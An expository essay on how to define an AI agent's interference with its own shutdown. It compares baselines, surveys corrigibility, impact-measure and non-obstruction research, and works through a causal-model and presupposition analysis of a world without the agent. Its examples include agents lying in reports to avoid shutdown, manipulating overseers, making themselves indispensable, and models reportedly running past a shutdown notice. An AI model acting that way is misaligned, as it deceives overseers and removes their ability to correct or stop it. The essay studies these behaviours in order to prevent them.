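# Judging an AI system's interference with its own shutdown against a world without the agent

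## What counts as interfering with an AI system's shutdown?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or operating other software. Its overseers are the people entitled to decide whether it keeps running, and the shutdown decision is their choice, at a given time, to stop it or let it run. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the law and governance of stopping AI agents, an AI system differs from a machine such as a lathe because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to do so, since it will usually achieve more if it keeps running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews experiments in which some leading language models went on solving problems past an announced shutdown.

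The obvious remedy is a rule that the agent must not interfere with the shutdown decision. Interfering with a decision means changing its outcome from what it would otherwise have been, so the rule has to specify what "otherwise" means. One natural option, called full absence here, is to compare the actual decision with what the overseers would have decided if the agent had never existed. But without the agent there would be nothing to shut down, and so apparently no decision to compare with.

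No paper seems to study this puzzle for its own sake. The relevant ideas come from related work on penalties for changing the world too much, on whether switching an AI on leaves people worse off than leaving it off, on question-answering systems that learn from the times when nobody reads their answers, and on causal models of shutdown.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual form. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the default reasons a goal-directed agent has to resist. They list four conditions:

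- It must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It should tend to repair safety measures that break, shutdown buttons among them, or at least tell the programmers.
- It must keep the programmers able to correct it or stop it, including when it modifies itself or builds new subsystems.

The same paper has a second list, for a smaller problem in which the agent has a shutdown button and maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. The utility function should give the agent reason to shut down when somebody presses the button. It should give no reason to prevent the pressing, and none to press the button itself or get others to press it. It should favour building sub-agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too, and otherwise it should leave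 the agent pursuing its normal goal. Only this second list bans *causing* shutdown. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five demands.

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) reduces the list to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Corrigibility also requires the agent to repair the button and accept changes to its design.

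We can check whether an agent met Thornley's first requirement, obeying the shutdown button, by looking at the record of whether someone pressed it and whether the agent then stopped. The second requirement is harder to check because it forbids the agent from trying to prevent the pressing, so we need an idea of what the overseers would have done without the attempt.

Designers also can't expect an agent to meet the second requirement by default. Thornley proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Only an agent with no preference either way could be relied on to leave the button alone, and such agents are hard to make useful. Thornley imagines an agent built to discover facts, which can find zero to five facts in either a short run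 or a long one. If it prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and its preferences are complete and consistent, it must prefer one run to the other, and so have a preference about the button, in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

### Leave, Prevent and Cause

Thornley models the agent as choosing among three actions. If it chooses Leave, it keeps away from the button, and the overseers press the button with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. (Thorstad calls the third action Press when describing the model.) All three probabilities are the agent's own estimates.

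Whether an agent counts as preventing or causing shutdown depends on g, the baseline probability that the overseers press the button. Suppose that after the agent acts, they press it with probability 0.1. The agent prevented shutdown if g was 0.3, caused it if g was 0.02, and did neither if g was 0.1. Anyone who says that an agent influenced the shutdown decision therefore assumes some value for g, and with it some picture of the situation in which g holds.

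This raises no difficulty in the model, because Thornley stipulates that Leave is an available option and that humans have "total control" over the button under Leave. Real agents' options are not labelled this way. Thornley lists ways to keep people from a button without touching it: hiding behaviour they would dislike, dissuading them with misleading arguments, making promises or threats, enlisting other agents, and building a decoy. He sees no simple formula for deciding which actions manipulate the button. This worries him mainly as a training problem, since an agent penalised for blocking the button might become averse only to the particular methods it met in training.

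Soares and colleagues face the same difficulty. In their model, an action that manipulates the programmers makes them less likely to press the shutdown button than a "default" action would, while serving the agent's ordinary goal less well. They add that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might spend extra effort making sure that a new sub-agent is corrigible. Seeing this could reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button than under the default, without any manipulation.

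### Baselines

A baseline is an imagined situation that is compared with the actual one to measure an agent's influence. Thornley's g uses a baseline in which the agent exists but does not intervene. Researchers have developed other baselines for impact measures, which are penalties that discourage an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) distinguishes three baselines.

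The simplest baseline is the starting state, which compares the world now with the world when the agent began. It penalises the agent for changes it had nothing to do with, such as the moving hands of a clock. The inaction baseline instead uses the state that would have come about had the agent never acted. This removes the penalty for the clock but can give the agent an incentive to undo its own work. If an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have broken, the intact vase counts as an impact, because the vase is broken in the baseline. The agent may then collect its reward and smash the vase to match the baseline. Stepwise inaction avoids this by comparing acting with not acting afresh at each step, so the agent is not penalised repeatedly for one rescue.

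Doing nothing can still be a poor baseline for judging whether an agent interfered. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent compared with its own inaction is not penalized for side effects that inaction would also have produced. The paper suggests "following the road" as a better version of inaction, apparently for a driving agent, but concedes that such a default is hard to define independently of the task.

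All three baselines keep the agent in the world. The inaction baseline comes closest to removing it, and resembles a baseline in which developers build the agent but never switch it on. Even then, the overseers have an agent to make decisions about.

### An invented example

Some numbers make the differences easier to see. The following case is invented, and so is every probability in it.

An agent runs a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collect, clean and pass on data, for one week. With probability 0.2 it has a fault. A separate monitor watches the pipeline, flags a fault half the time, and never flags one that isn't there. At the end of the week the agent normally sends its overseers a report, and they then decide whether to shut it down. Their decision depends on what they have in front of them:

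| What the overseers have | Probability that they shut the agent down |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a fault (a flag from the monitor, or an admission in the report) | 0.9 |
| No flag, and a report that all is well | 0.05 |
| No flag, and an expected report is missing | 0.3 |
| No flag, and no report was ever expected | 0.1 |

The last two rows differ because silence is suspicious only where somebody was waiting to hear.

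Take first an agent that reports honestly. In faulty weeks it admits the fault, flag or no flag, and the overseers shut it down with probability 0.9. In the remaining weeks there is no flag and a truthful report that all is well, so the probability is 0.05. Altogether:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22

Now take an agent that reports every week that all is well. Only the monitor can expose it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the other 0.9 of cases the overseers have a clean report and no flag:

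0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135

The gap of 0.085 comes entirely from the weeks with an unflagged fault, which make up a tenth of all weeks. In those weeks, the false report lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.05.

Whether the second agent counts as preventing shutdown depends on the baseline. With the honest agent as the baseline, the second agent prevents shutdown by 0.085. If the weekly reassurance were the baseline, the same subtraction would show the honest agent causing shutdown by the same amount. Most people would choose honesty as the standard, with good reason, but the calculation can't justify that choice.

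### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each variable's causes determine its value. The pipeline has four variables: whether there is a fault (F), whether the monitor flags it (M), what the agent reports (R), and whether the overseers shut the agent down (S). Chance determines F, and M depends on F and chance. R depends on F through the agent's policy, and S depends on M and R as shown in the table.

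An intervention, written do(V = v), sets one variable to a value and leaves all the other rules as they are. Setting R to "all is well" cuts the link from the fault to the report, while the monitor and the overseers work as before. The probability of shutdown under this intervention is 0.135, the same as for the agent that always reassures.

Intervening to make a report clean differs from observing a clean report. If an honest agent's report happens to be clean, there was no fault and therefore no flag, so the probability of shutdown is 0.05. If someone imposes a clean report instead, the probability is 0.135, because the report is then not evidence about the fault.

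Soares and colleagues found a case where an agent goes wrong by confusing conditioning on an unpressed shutdown button with intervening to keep it unpressed. Their attempted remedy for the shutdown problem adjusts the agent's utility so that it expects the same amount whether or not the programmers press the button. As a result, the agent evaluates each action by assuming the button stays unpressed. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Given that arm, an unpressed button implies heads, so the plan looks to be worth 10 and the agent builds it, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. If the agent had instead evaluated the plan under do(button unpressed), the coin would have stayed fair and the arm would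 have been worth 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues suggest roughly this kind of counterfactual reasoning as a possible repair and leave the details to future work.

A causal model is useful for judging interference because it requires us to state the baseline explicitly. We do this by specifying a variable, the value it takes in the imagined case, and the rules that still hold around it.

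### One-sided and two-sided constraints

Soares and colleagues' second list and Thornley's requirements both contain a two-sided constraint, which forbids causing shutdown as well as preventing it. A one-sided constraint forbids only preventing it. If p is the probability of shutdown given what the agent actually did and b is the probability in the baseline, the two-sided constraint requires p = b and the one-sided constraint requires p ≥ b.

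The case for counting both causing and preventing shutdown as interference rests on what an agent might do to get itself stopped. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent that values shutdown highly but cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press the button for it. A milder version applies to the pipeline. An agent that confesses to a fault every week gets shut down with probability 0.9, whether or not the fault is real. It has taken the decision away from the overseers about as thoroughly as an agent that lies to avoid shutdown.

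Thorstad drops the second side, the ban on causing shutdown requests, because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His version asks that an agent, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests, and that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. His reason for dropping the ban seems right for truthful warnings. In a week with an unflagged fault, the honest pipeline agent's admission raises the chance of shutdown from 0.05 to 0.9, and a rule should not forbid that. But dropping the ban also allows false confessions and deliberate damage, which his reason does not cover. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends agents that aim at their own shutdown, and considers their incentive to manipulate humans into it a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues did.

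How much the choice between the one-sided and two-sided rules matters depends on the baseline. If the baseline is honest reporting, an honest agent doesn't differ from it and passes both rules. If the baseline is constant reassurance, the honest agent fails the two-sided rule but passes the one-sided rule. The one-sided rule therefore still gives the right result for honest agents when the baseline is set too low. However, it also passes the liar, because the liar matches that baseline exactly.

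Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so an agent that gives weight to human preferences may come to favour stopping once somebody has asked. This is a reasonable ground for optimism that such an agent would obey a request. It is less reassuring about the period before any request, because an agent whose reports keep its overseers calm will seldom be asked to stop.

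### Priority over the task

However the rule against interference is defined, it has to compete with the agent's task. One way to protect the rule is to give it lexical priority. The term comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use the standard definition from ethics: one requirement is lexically prior to another if an agent must uphold the first no matter how many violations of the second result.

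A large finite weight on shutdown does not guarantee compliance, since enough task value can outweigh it. With an infinite weight, every compliant option scores infinity, so the agent can't tell good compliant work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues propose a two-layer score that puts the shutdown instruction ahead of the task. Their formula takes the instruction as given, so it covers how the agent responds to an instruction but not how the agent may influence which instruction it receives. They also note a known problem with such hierarchies. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a strict priority on "do not kill" might forbid an agent to drive at all. A strict ban on influencing shutdown risks the same problem, since almost any report influences the overseers a little.

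Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works out an ordering in more detail. His agent has five separate scores. In descending order of priority, they reward deference (waiting for human approval), keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Finite weights are enough to maintain the priority because the size of the task score never exceeds a bound B. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting without approval lowers the weighted sum by 2α₁. The other scores can offset this by at most 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from low impact and 2Bα₅ from the task. Nayebi therefore requires α₁ to be greater than α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅. Given that and two similar conditions, he proves that in a single round the best policy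 always waits, leaves the switch usable and tells the truth.

The guarantee is harder to secure over many rounds. Nayebi's theorem for that case requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, where γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before it. The margin that protects low impact is at most α₄, and the sum is always more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below one ninth. An agent that plans a week's work would need a γ far closer to 1.

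The ordering determines how much interference matters, but a separate clause has to define interference. In Nayebi's definition for repeated rounds, no move may disable, hide or press the off-switch, and no move may leave the expected loss of human control higher than it would be after a no-op, a move that does nothing. His low-impact score uses a different baseline, an imaginary inaction that leaves the world exactly as it is, which brings back the problem of the clock. The constraint therefore contains two baselines, both of which assume an agent that is present and idle. Because the constraint outranks the task, no amount of good work can make up for it if either baseline leads to a wrong judgment of the agent. In the pipeline, an agent that is idle on the day a report is due sends nothing, and the overseers respond to an unexpected silence with a shutdown probability of 0.3, compared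 with 0.05 after a clean report.

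## Who has compared an AI with a world that lacks it?

An idle agent still influences overseers who expected to hear from it, so comparing the world with the agent to a world without it looks like a direct way to isolate what the agent adds. A rule against interference concerns only what the agent adds, because it is a side constraint, a limit on what an agent may do while it pursues its goals. Under such a rule, the agent doesn't have to bring about the best possible shutdown decision, and it isn't at fault when overseers are careless for reasons of their own.

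### The same test in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have tried a similar comparison to separate doing harm from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a version by Frances Kamm. When an agent lets somebody die, the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help at that time. Kamm thinks this can make letting die more acceptable than killing, because the victim has a stronger claim against the agent to what he has independently of the agent's current efforts.

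In the pipeline example, the overseers get the monitor's flags without the agent's help. Suppressing a flag therefore takes away something they already had, whereas keeping quiet about an unflagged fault only withholds something they needed the agent's help to get. By Kamm's reasoning, the suppression would be worse. That seems right, but the reasoning may be too lenient about the silence, because an agent owes more to overseers who deploy it and rely on its reports than a stranger would.

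Kamm's comparison removes the agent's current help but leaves the agent in the world. A more drastic test asks whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This works in simple cases. If I hold someone's head under water until he drowns, he would have lived if I had never existed, so I killed him. If he is already drowning and I don't help, he would have drowned anyway, so I allowed his death.

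The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two other cases in which the test fails. In one, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test wrongly implies that the king killed him. In the other, an SS officer, Franz, tortures a prisoner to death, but his colleague Hans would have done the same at the same moment if Franz had been absent, so the test wrongly implies that Franz merely allowed the death.

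Philosophers have responded by keeping the agent in the comparison world and changing only its behavior. Alan Donagan asked what would have happened if the agent had not acted at the relevant moment. Jonathan Bennett objected with the case of Henry, whose hand will jerk and set off an alarm unless he controls a muscular spasm. By Donagan's test, Henry keeps the alarm silent if he controls the spasm, although he seems only to have refrained from setting it off. Shelly Kagan considered removing only the particular thing the agent did. The distinction between doing and allowing then disappears, because someone who watches a swimmer drown could have reacted differently and saved her.

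These cases count against using the agent's absence to define doing harm. They are less decisive against using it as a baseline for an AI system, because designers may be able to arrange the situation so that no Hans is waiting to take over and the agent's mere existence changes little.

### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to arrange things in roughly this way. They were worried about powerful AIs with simple goals. An AI told to cure a person's cancer, for example, could satisfy the literal instruction by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Listing everything such an AI must not do is hard, so they proposed to penalise it for changing the world much at all. Its utility function would be

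U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They want u to have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without great difficulty, so that it can't justify a large impact with an ever larger gain on the task.

Measuring R requires a baseline, and they chose the world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. So that the AI can assign probabilities to that world, they make turning it on depend on chance. The signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X that it doesn't. The AI can then compare its expectations about the world given X with those given ¬X. This works even if X is almost certain, because the expectations given ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X is.

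*Reduced impact AI*, a post on the same approach, first uses full absence as its baseline. It divides the probability of some later state of the world if "the AI existed" by its probability if the AI never existed. A ratio near 1 means that the later world contains little evidence of the AI. But the post then defines the AI's existence by whether an electron travels down a wire, so "never existed" comes to mean that the developers built the AI and it failed to start, which is the never-switched-on baseline.

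Any AI changes the position of some atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein need to ignore differences that don't matter. They describe each world by a long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, perhaps billions of them, leaving out any that depend too directly on whether the AI is on. Worlds that agree on the whole list count as the same. They call this coarse-graining. If V is a complete list of values, then one version of the penalty is the largest gap in probability for any such list:

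R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Suppose there are two yes-or-no facts, and that without the AI each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. An AI that makes the first fact "yes" raises two combinations to 0.5 and lowers the other two to zero, so R is 0.25. Now suppose there are ten such facts and the AI still controls only the first. Without the AI, each of the 1,024 combinations has a probability of about 0.001. The AI doubles half of these probabilities and reduces the rest to zero, so R is only about 0.001. An AI that determined all ten facts would have an R of almost 1.

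This formula therefore penalises an AI that forces the whole world into one state, the kind of takeover Armstrong and Levinstein feared, but it hardly penalises an AI that controls one fact on a long list. That would be a serious weakness in a rule about shutdown, since whether the overseers stop the agent is a single fact. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the measure could also work. Adding up all the gaps instead of taking the largest would give a total of 1 whether there are two facts or ten.

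They also suggest other measures. One requires that learning whether X happened make little expected difference to any of a large set of utility functions, chosen to cover what people might care about. Another is how much data about the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. They compare a low-impact AI with a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record.

### Supposing that the AI never started

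The AI can suppose that the signal failed (¬X) either by conditioning on ¬X or by intervening, written do(¬X). Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but say a counterfactual supposition may be better for studying what X causes rather than what X is evidence for.

Conditioning on ¬X and intervening with do(¬X) can give very different baselines. Suppose, for illustration, that the gas blocks the signal once in a million times, and that a power cut, which also stops the signal, happens once in ten thousand. Given ¬X, the probability of a power cut is about 99%, so the AI appears to have caused all the ordinary activity that a power cut would have prevented. Under do(¬X), that probability stays at one in ten thousand. A rule against interference is about what the agent causes, so the intervention looks like the better choice. The two baselines are nearly the same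 if noise in the gas is the only thing likely to stop the signal and is unconnected with anything else that matters.

Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably doubt their probability estimates and try again. If they succeeded a minute later, the world given ¬X might look much like the world given X by the end of the year, however drastic the AI's actions were, because the restarted AI would have done the same things. The restarted AI plays the part of Hans, and R would be low whether or not the AI did any harm. Armstrong and Levinstein think that methods from related work could make the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but they leave the details aside.

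They also recommend boxing the AI, which means confining it to a sealed environment. The box is meant to keep people from seeing whether the AI is active, rather than to stop it from acting on the world, as is usually proposed. Any visible impact then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence. A side constraint needs this separation, but it is hard to combine with a shutdown decision, because overseers deciding whether to stop an agent need to know that it is running.

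A boxed AI has to produce something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein note that news of its having done anything might spread and affect AI development or economic policy. The AI might then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact, so they consider exempting its messages from the penalty. If the AI fails to start, another system sends a random message in its place, and the penalty compares worlds in which the same message was sent. This limits the AI's impact by other routes, but the message itself may still be dangerous. The exemption is wrong for shutdown decisions because an agent's reports are often its main way of influencing its overseers.

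Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, that each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each counts as low-impact if the other is assumed to be off, because one coordinate alone achieves nothing, but together they deflect the asteroid. If Alice and Bob are robots that can observe each other, each has to act as if the other is off while seeing that it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined in that case.

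Naiff and Goel's review of this work, *Low-impact agency* (2023), groups the world in which the AI never started with the baseline in which it never acts. Both give the agent an incentive to undo its earlier effects, the same incentive that led to the smashed vase. Naiff and Goel accept that some undoing is good, such as a robot closing a door it had to open. They worry more about an agent that reverses changes made long ago, after other people have made decisions that rely on them. In the pipeline, an agent whose honest admission had raised the chance of shutdown could bring the world closer to the baseline by talking its overseers out of their concern.

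### Non-obstruction

Non-obstruction compares what people can achieve with the AI on and with it off. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on doesn't lower the human's attainable value for any goal in the set. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit the idea to Turner (2020), who suggested it is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible AI systems.

Attainable value depends on what the human would do, so the definition needs a human policy function, written pol. It takes a goal P and returns the plan that this human would follow in pursuit of P. If P is painting the walls blue, pol(P) is the human's plan for painting them blue. The human need not be a perfect planner. If an AI could trick people into following bad plans, the loss would appear as a lower attainable value. For a set of goals S, the condition is:

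V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S

Here V_P(on) is the expected payoff, judged by goal P, if the human switches the AI on and then follows pol(P) while the AI follows its own policy. V_P(off) is the same quantity if the human leaves the AI off. Turner's definition supposes that the human actually pursues each goal in turn, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein compare how the world is expected to turn out according to each of many utility functions.

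Turner's small game has three outcomes: pancakes, donuts and dogs. The human first decides whether to switch the AI on. If the AI is off, the human can choose only donuts or dogs. If it is on, the AI picks one of the three outcomes. In this example, which uses invented payoffs, the pancake-lover's goal makes pancakes worth 10, donuts 4 and dogs 2. The dog-lover's goal makes pancakes worth 2, donuts 4 and dogs 10.

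| What happens | Pancake-lover's value | Dog-lover's value | Goals obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, human chooses | 4 | 10 | (baseline) |
| AI on, picks pancakes | 10 | 2 | dog-lover's |
| AI on, picks donuts | 4 | 4 | dog-lover's |
| AI on, picks dogs | 2 | 10 | pancake-lover's |

With the AI off, the human chooses according to their goal, but the AI makes the same pick whatever the goal is, so any pick obstructs at least one goal. If we add a move that lets the AI hand the choice back to the human, with pancakes now available, both values become 10 and the AI obstructs neither goal. Non-obstruction is a reason to want corrigibility because an AI that people can redirect is useful to them whichever goal they turn out to have.

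The definition is based on outcomes, so an agent can meet it and still interfere with a decision. An AI that nobody could shut down would still be non-obstructive if it hid somewhere, used almost no resources and never got in anyone's way. An AI could also be non-obstructive while lying to avoid shutdown. Suppose the overseers value a week with the pipeline agent that always reports "all is well" at 7, a week with an honest agent at 9, and a week without any agent at 3. If the comparison is similar for their other goals, the lying agent is non-obstructive, because its work is worth more than the harm from its lies. The result also depends on what people would do with the AI off, which is open to dispute.

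### The closest work on shutdown

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to limit how much a powerful AI changes the world, and Turner wanted to explain why corrigibility is valuable. Neither proposal was meant to define interference with a shutdown decision. Nobody seems to have published a definition of such interference that uses the agent's absence as the baseline.

The closest formal work is by Carey and Everitt. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends with it. It can steer the conversation to influence whether the person asks it to shut down, and it can ignore the request by opening a new chat window. They adapt non-obstruction to this setting, but they compare the agent with the same agent shut down. The agent is non-obstructive for a given set of human values if people can expect to do at least as well with its actual behaviour as they would if it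 shut down.

They prove that, under restrictions on how people's values and behaviour may vary, an agent is non-obstructive in this sense if and only if it shuts down whenever a person asks and ensures that the person asks whenever stopping looks better given the available information. This result is useful to overseers because it links non-obstruction to how the agent behaves around shutdown.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge a weakness in comparing an agent with a stopped one, which is that the agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's scheduling and dismantles the old system, and the hospital scores 5 with the agent running, −20 if the staff stop it now, and 8 if it had never arrived. Keeping the agent running is much better than stopping it, but the hospital is still worse off than if the agent had never arrived. Comparing with a world that never had the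 agent reveals this harm, because the agent's earlier actions can't make that baseline worse.

Carey and Everitt close the loophole with a condition they call caution, which requires the expected value of shutting the agent down to be at least zero. Nayebi restates the condition for his own model of a human and an AI. Zero stands for a neutral level of value, which the user of the model chooses. If the user set it to the value of a world in which nobody deployed the agent, the hospital agent would fail the condition. But that world would serve only as a standard for how well off people should be after a shutdown, and wouldn't show what the overseers would have decided without the agent.

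## Is there a shutdown decision where the agent never existed?

The apparent lack of a shutdown decision under full absence is easier to examine as an argument in steps:

1. An agent interferes with a shutdown decision only if the decision, or its probability, differs from what it would have been in the baseline.
2. In the full-absence baseline, the agent never existed.
3. Overseers can shut an agent down, or let it run, only if there is an agent.
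4. So in the full-absence baseline, the overseers neither shut the agent down nor let it run.
5. A decision can neither differ from nor match a decision that nobody made.
6. So, judged against full absence, no agent interferes with its shutdown, and no agent refrains from interfering.

If the argument is sound, a rule based on the agent's full absence gives no result for any agent. A designer who turns the rule into a penalty would then have a practical problem, because the program has to subtract some number. If it treats the missing number as zero, the penalty doesn't constrain the agent.

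### Testing the steps

Step 1 uses the ordinary idea that influence is measured by comparison with a baseline. Someone could reject it and define interference by the agent's methods, such as lying to the overseers, but such a rule would need no baseline.

Supposing that the agent never existed (step 2) is also unobjectionable, since its developers could have run out of money or built something else. The best-known philosophical account of such suppositions, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, has no difficulty with this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the account makes "if A had been so, C would have been so" true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds, and Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. If A holds in no relevant possible world, the conditional is true whatever C is. If the agent's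 absence were impossible in this way, it would be true both that the overseers would have shut the agent down had it never existed and that they would have let it run.

But many questions about worlds without the agent have answers, such as who would have cleaned the data or whether the company would have hired more staff. Likewise, the moral philosophers' test makes sense because a drowning swimmer would exist even without the bystander.

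Asking about "the shutdown decision" in a world without the agent raises a problem of presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition inspired by Peter Strawson, under which one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is true or false. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) uses the example "Kepler died in misery", which is neither true nor false unless Kepler existed.

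"The overseers shut the agent down" presupposes that there is an agent and that it was running. The second presupposition arises because shutting something down means stopping it, and "stop" presupposes prior activity, just as "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The never-switched-on baseline therefore has its own difficulty, because the overseers in that world have an agent but can only decide whether to start it.

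The if-clause of a conditional can supply what the then-clause presupposes, as in "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts." But the conditional is defective when the if-clause denies the presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If Fred didn't leave then Mary knows that Fred left", where "knows" presupposes that Fred left. "If the agent had never existed, the overseers would have shut it down" has the same defect, since shutting down the agent presupposes that it existed.

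Bertrand Russell, unlike Strawson, held that "The King of France is bald" is false when France has no king, because the sentence includes the claim that there is one. The dispute makes little difference to step 4. In a world without the agent, "they shut the agent down" and "they let the agent run" both lack a truth value according to Strawson and are both false according to Russell, so on either view the overseers took neither option.

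The same point holds for probabilities. When overseers decide about an agent, the probability that they shut it down and the probability that they let it run add up to 1. For the honest pipeline agent, they are 0.22 and 0.78. In a world without the agent, both are 0. The probability of shutdown in that world can't serve as the baseline b, because in the rule against interference, b = 0 means that the overseers are certain to let the agent run, and the probability of that is also 0.

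One objection to step 3 is that people can make decisions about things that don't exist. If somebody tricked overseers into believing that an agent was running, the overseers might press the shutdown button, and their decision would be real even though it stopped nothing. Strictly speaking, then, a successful shutdown requires an agent, but a decision to shut one down does not. This does little to help the full absence comparison, because in the closest worlds without the agent, nobody pretends that there is one. A designer who wants to compare against a world with a pretend agent has to specify that explicitly and say how the pretend agent behaves.

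### Setting a variable and deleting it

The obstacle can be stated more exactly in a structural causal model. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) discusses an example. If Jones had never been born, he would never have died, so a simple counterfactual theory seems to make his birth a cause of his death. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a model with two variables, where B is 1 if Jones is born and 0 if not, and D is 1 if he dies shortly before his eightieth birthday and 0 if he lives on. Both values of D presuppose that Jones was born, so D has no value when B is 0. They conclude that a modeller who includes D can't infer that Jones's birth caused his death.

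The pipeline model has the same structure if we add a variable A, which is 1 if the agent exists and 0 if it doesn't. We can then ask what happens to S, the shutdown decision, under do(A = 0). In Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, each variable has a fixed set of possible values, and the equation for S must return one of S's values for every combination of the other variables' values. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on updating causal models, describes the result of an intervention as a new model over the same set of variables. So S remains in the model after do(A = 0), and its equation must still return "shut down" or "let run".

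The table of probabilities in the pipeline example doesn't cover a world where the agent never existed (A = 0). In one row, the monitor flags nothing, nobody ever expected a report, and the overseers shut the agent down with probability 0.1. But that row assumes there is an agent to shut down. If we reused it for A = 0, the equation would give a probability for a decision that nobody faces.

Deleting S would describe the world without the agent more accurately, but it produces a second model with a different list of variables, so it isn't an intervention. A rule that compares two values of S can be applied only if both models contain S.

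A modeller could instead give S a third value, "no decision". Halpern and Hitchcock recommend this kind of change for a different example, in which soldiers obey a major over a sergeant when their orders conflict. A variable that records only whether the major ordered a march can't represent a conflict, so they add a value for "some other order". With a third value for S, step 5 fails, because a decision to shut the agent down differs from "no decision".

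Unfortunately, it differs by the same amount for every agent that the overseers decide about:

| | Shut down | Let run | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-absence baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest agent | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Agent that always reports "all is well" | 0.135 | 0.865 | 0 |

A standard measure of the distance between two such rows is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Both agents are at distance 1 from the baseline, the largest possible value. An agent that sat idle all week would be too.

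Halpern and Hitchcock also give a reason to discount this distance. Following Lewis, they require that the variables in a causal model not stand for logically related events. If Martha hadn't said "hello", she couldn't have said "hello" loudly, but saying it didn't cause her to say it loudly. Shutdown and existence are related in the same way, because no intervention could bring about a world where the agent never existed and the overseers shut it down. The dependence of S on A is therefore at least partly logical, and a measure that includes it counts against the agent something it didn't do.

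### The variables Armstrong and Levinstein leave out

Armstrong and Levinstein faced a similar problem and excluded from their list any fact tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. The list could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Their other measures need similar exclusions. When they test whether learning that the AI is on matters more than learning other facts, those facts have to be compatible with both the AI being on and the AI never having started. When they test whether the AI's being on affects a large set of utility functions, they have to remove any function that depends directly on whether it is on. They also reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, because the AI's being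 on has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other, which makes the divergence infinite however little the AI does.

By this standard the shutdown decision would have to be excluded too, and the objection to it is stronger than the objection to electricity use. The only problem with electricity use is that it reveals whether the AI is on. It still has a value in both worlds, because an AI that never started uses none. The decision to stop a running AI has no value in the world where the AI isn't running.

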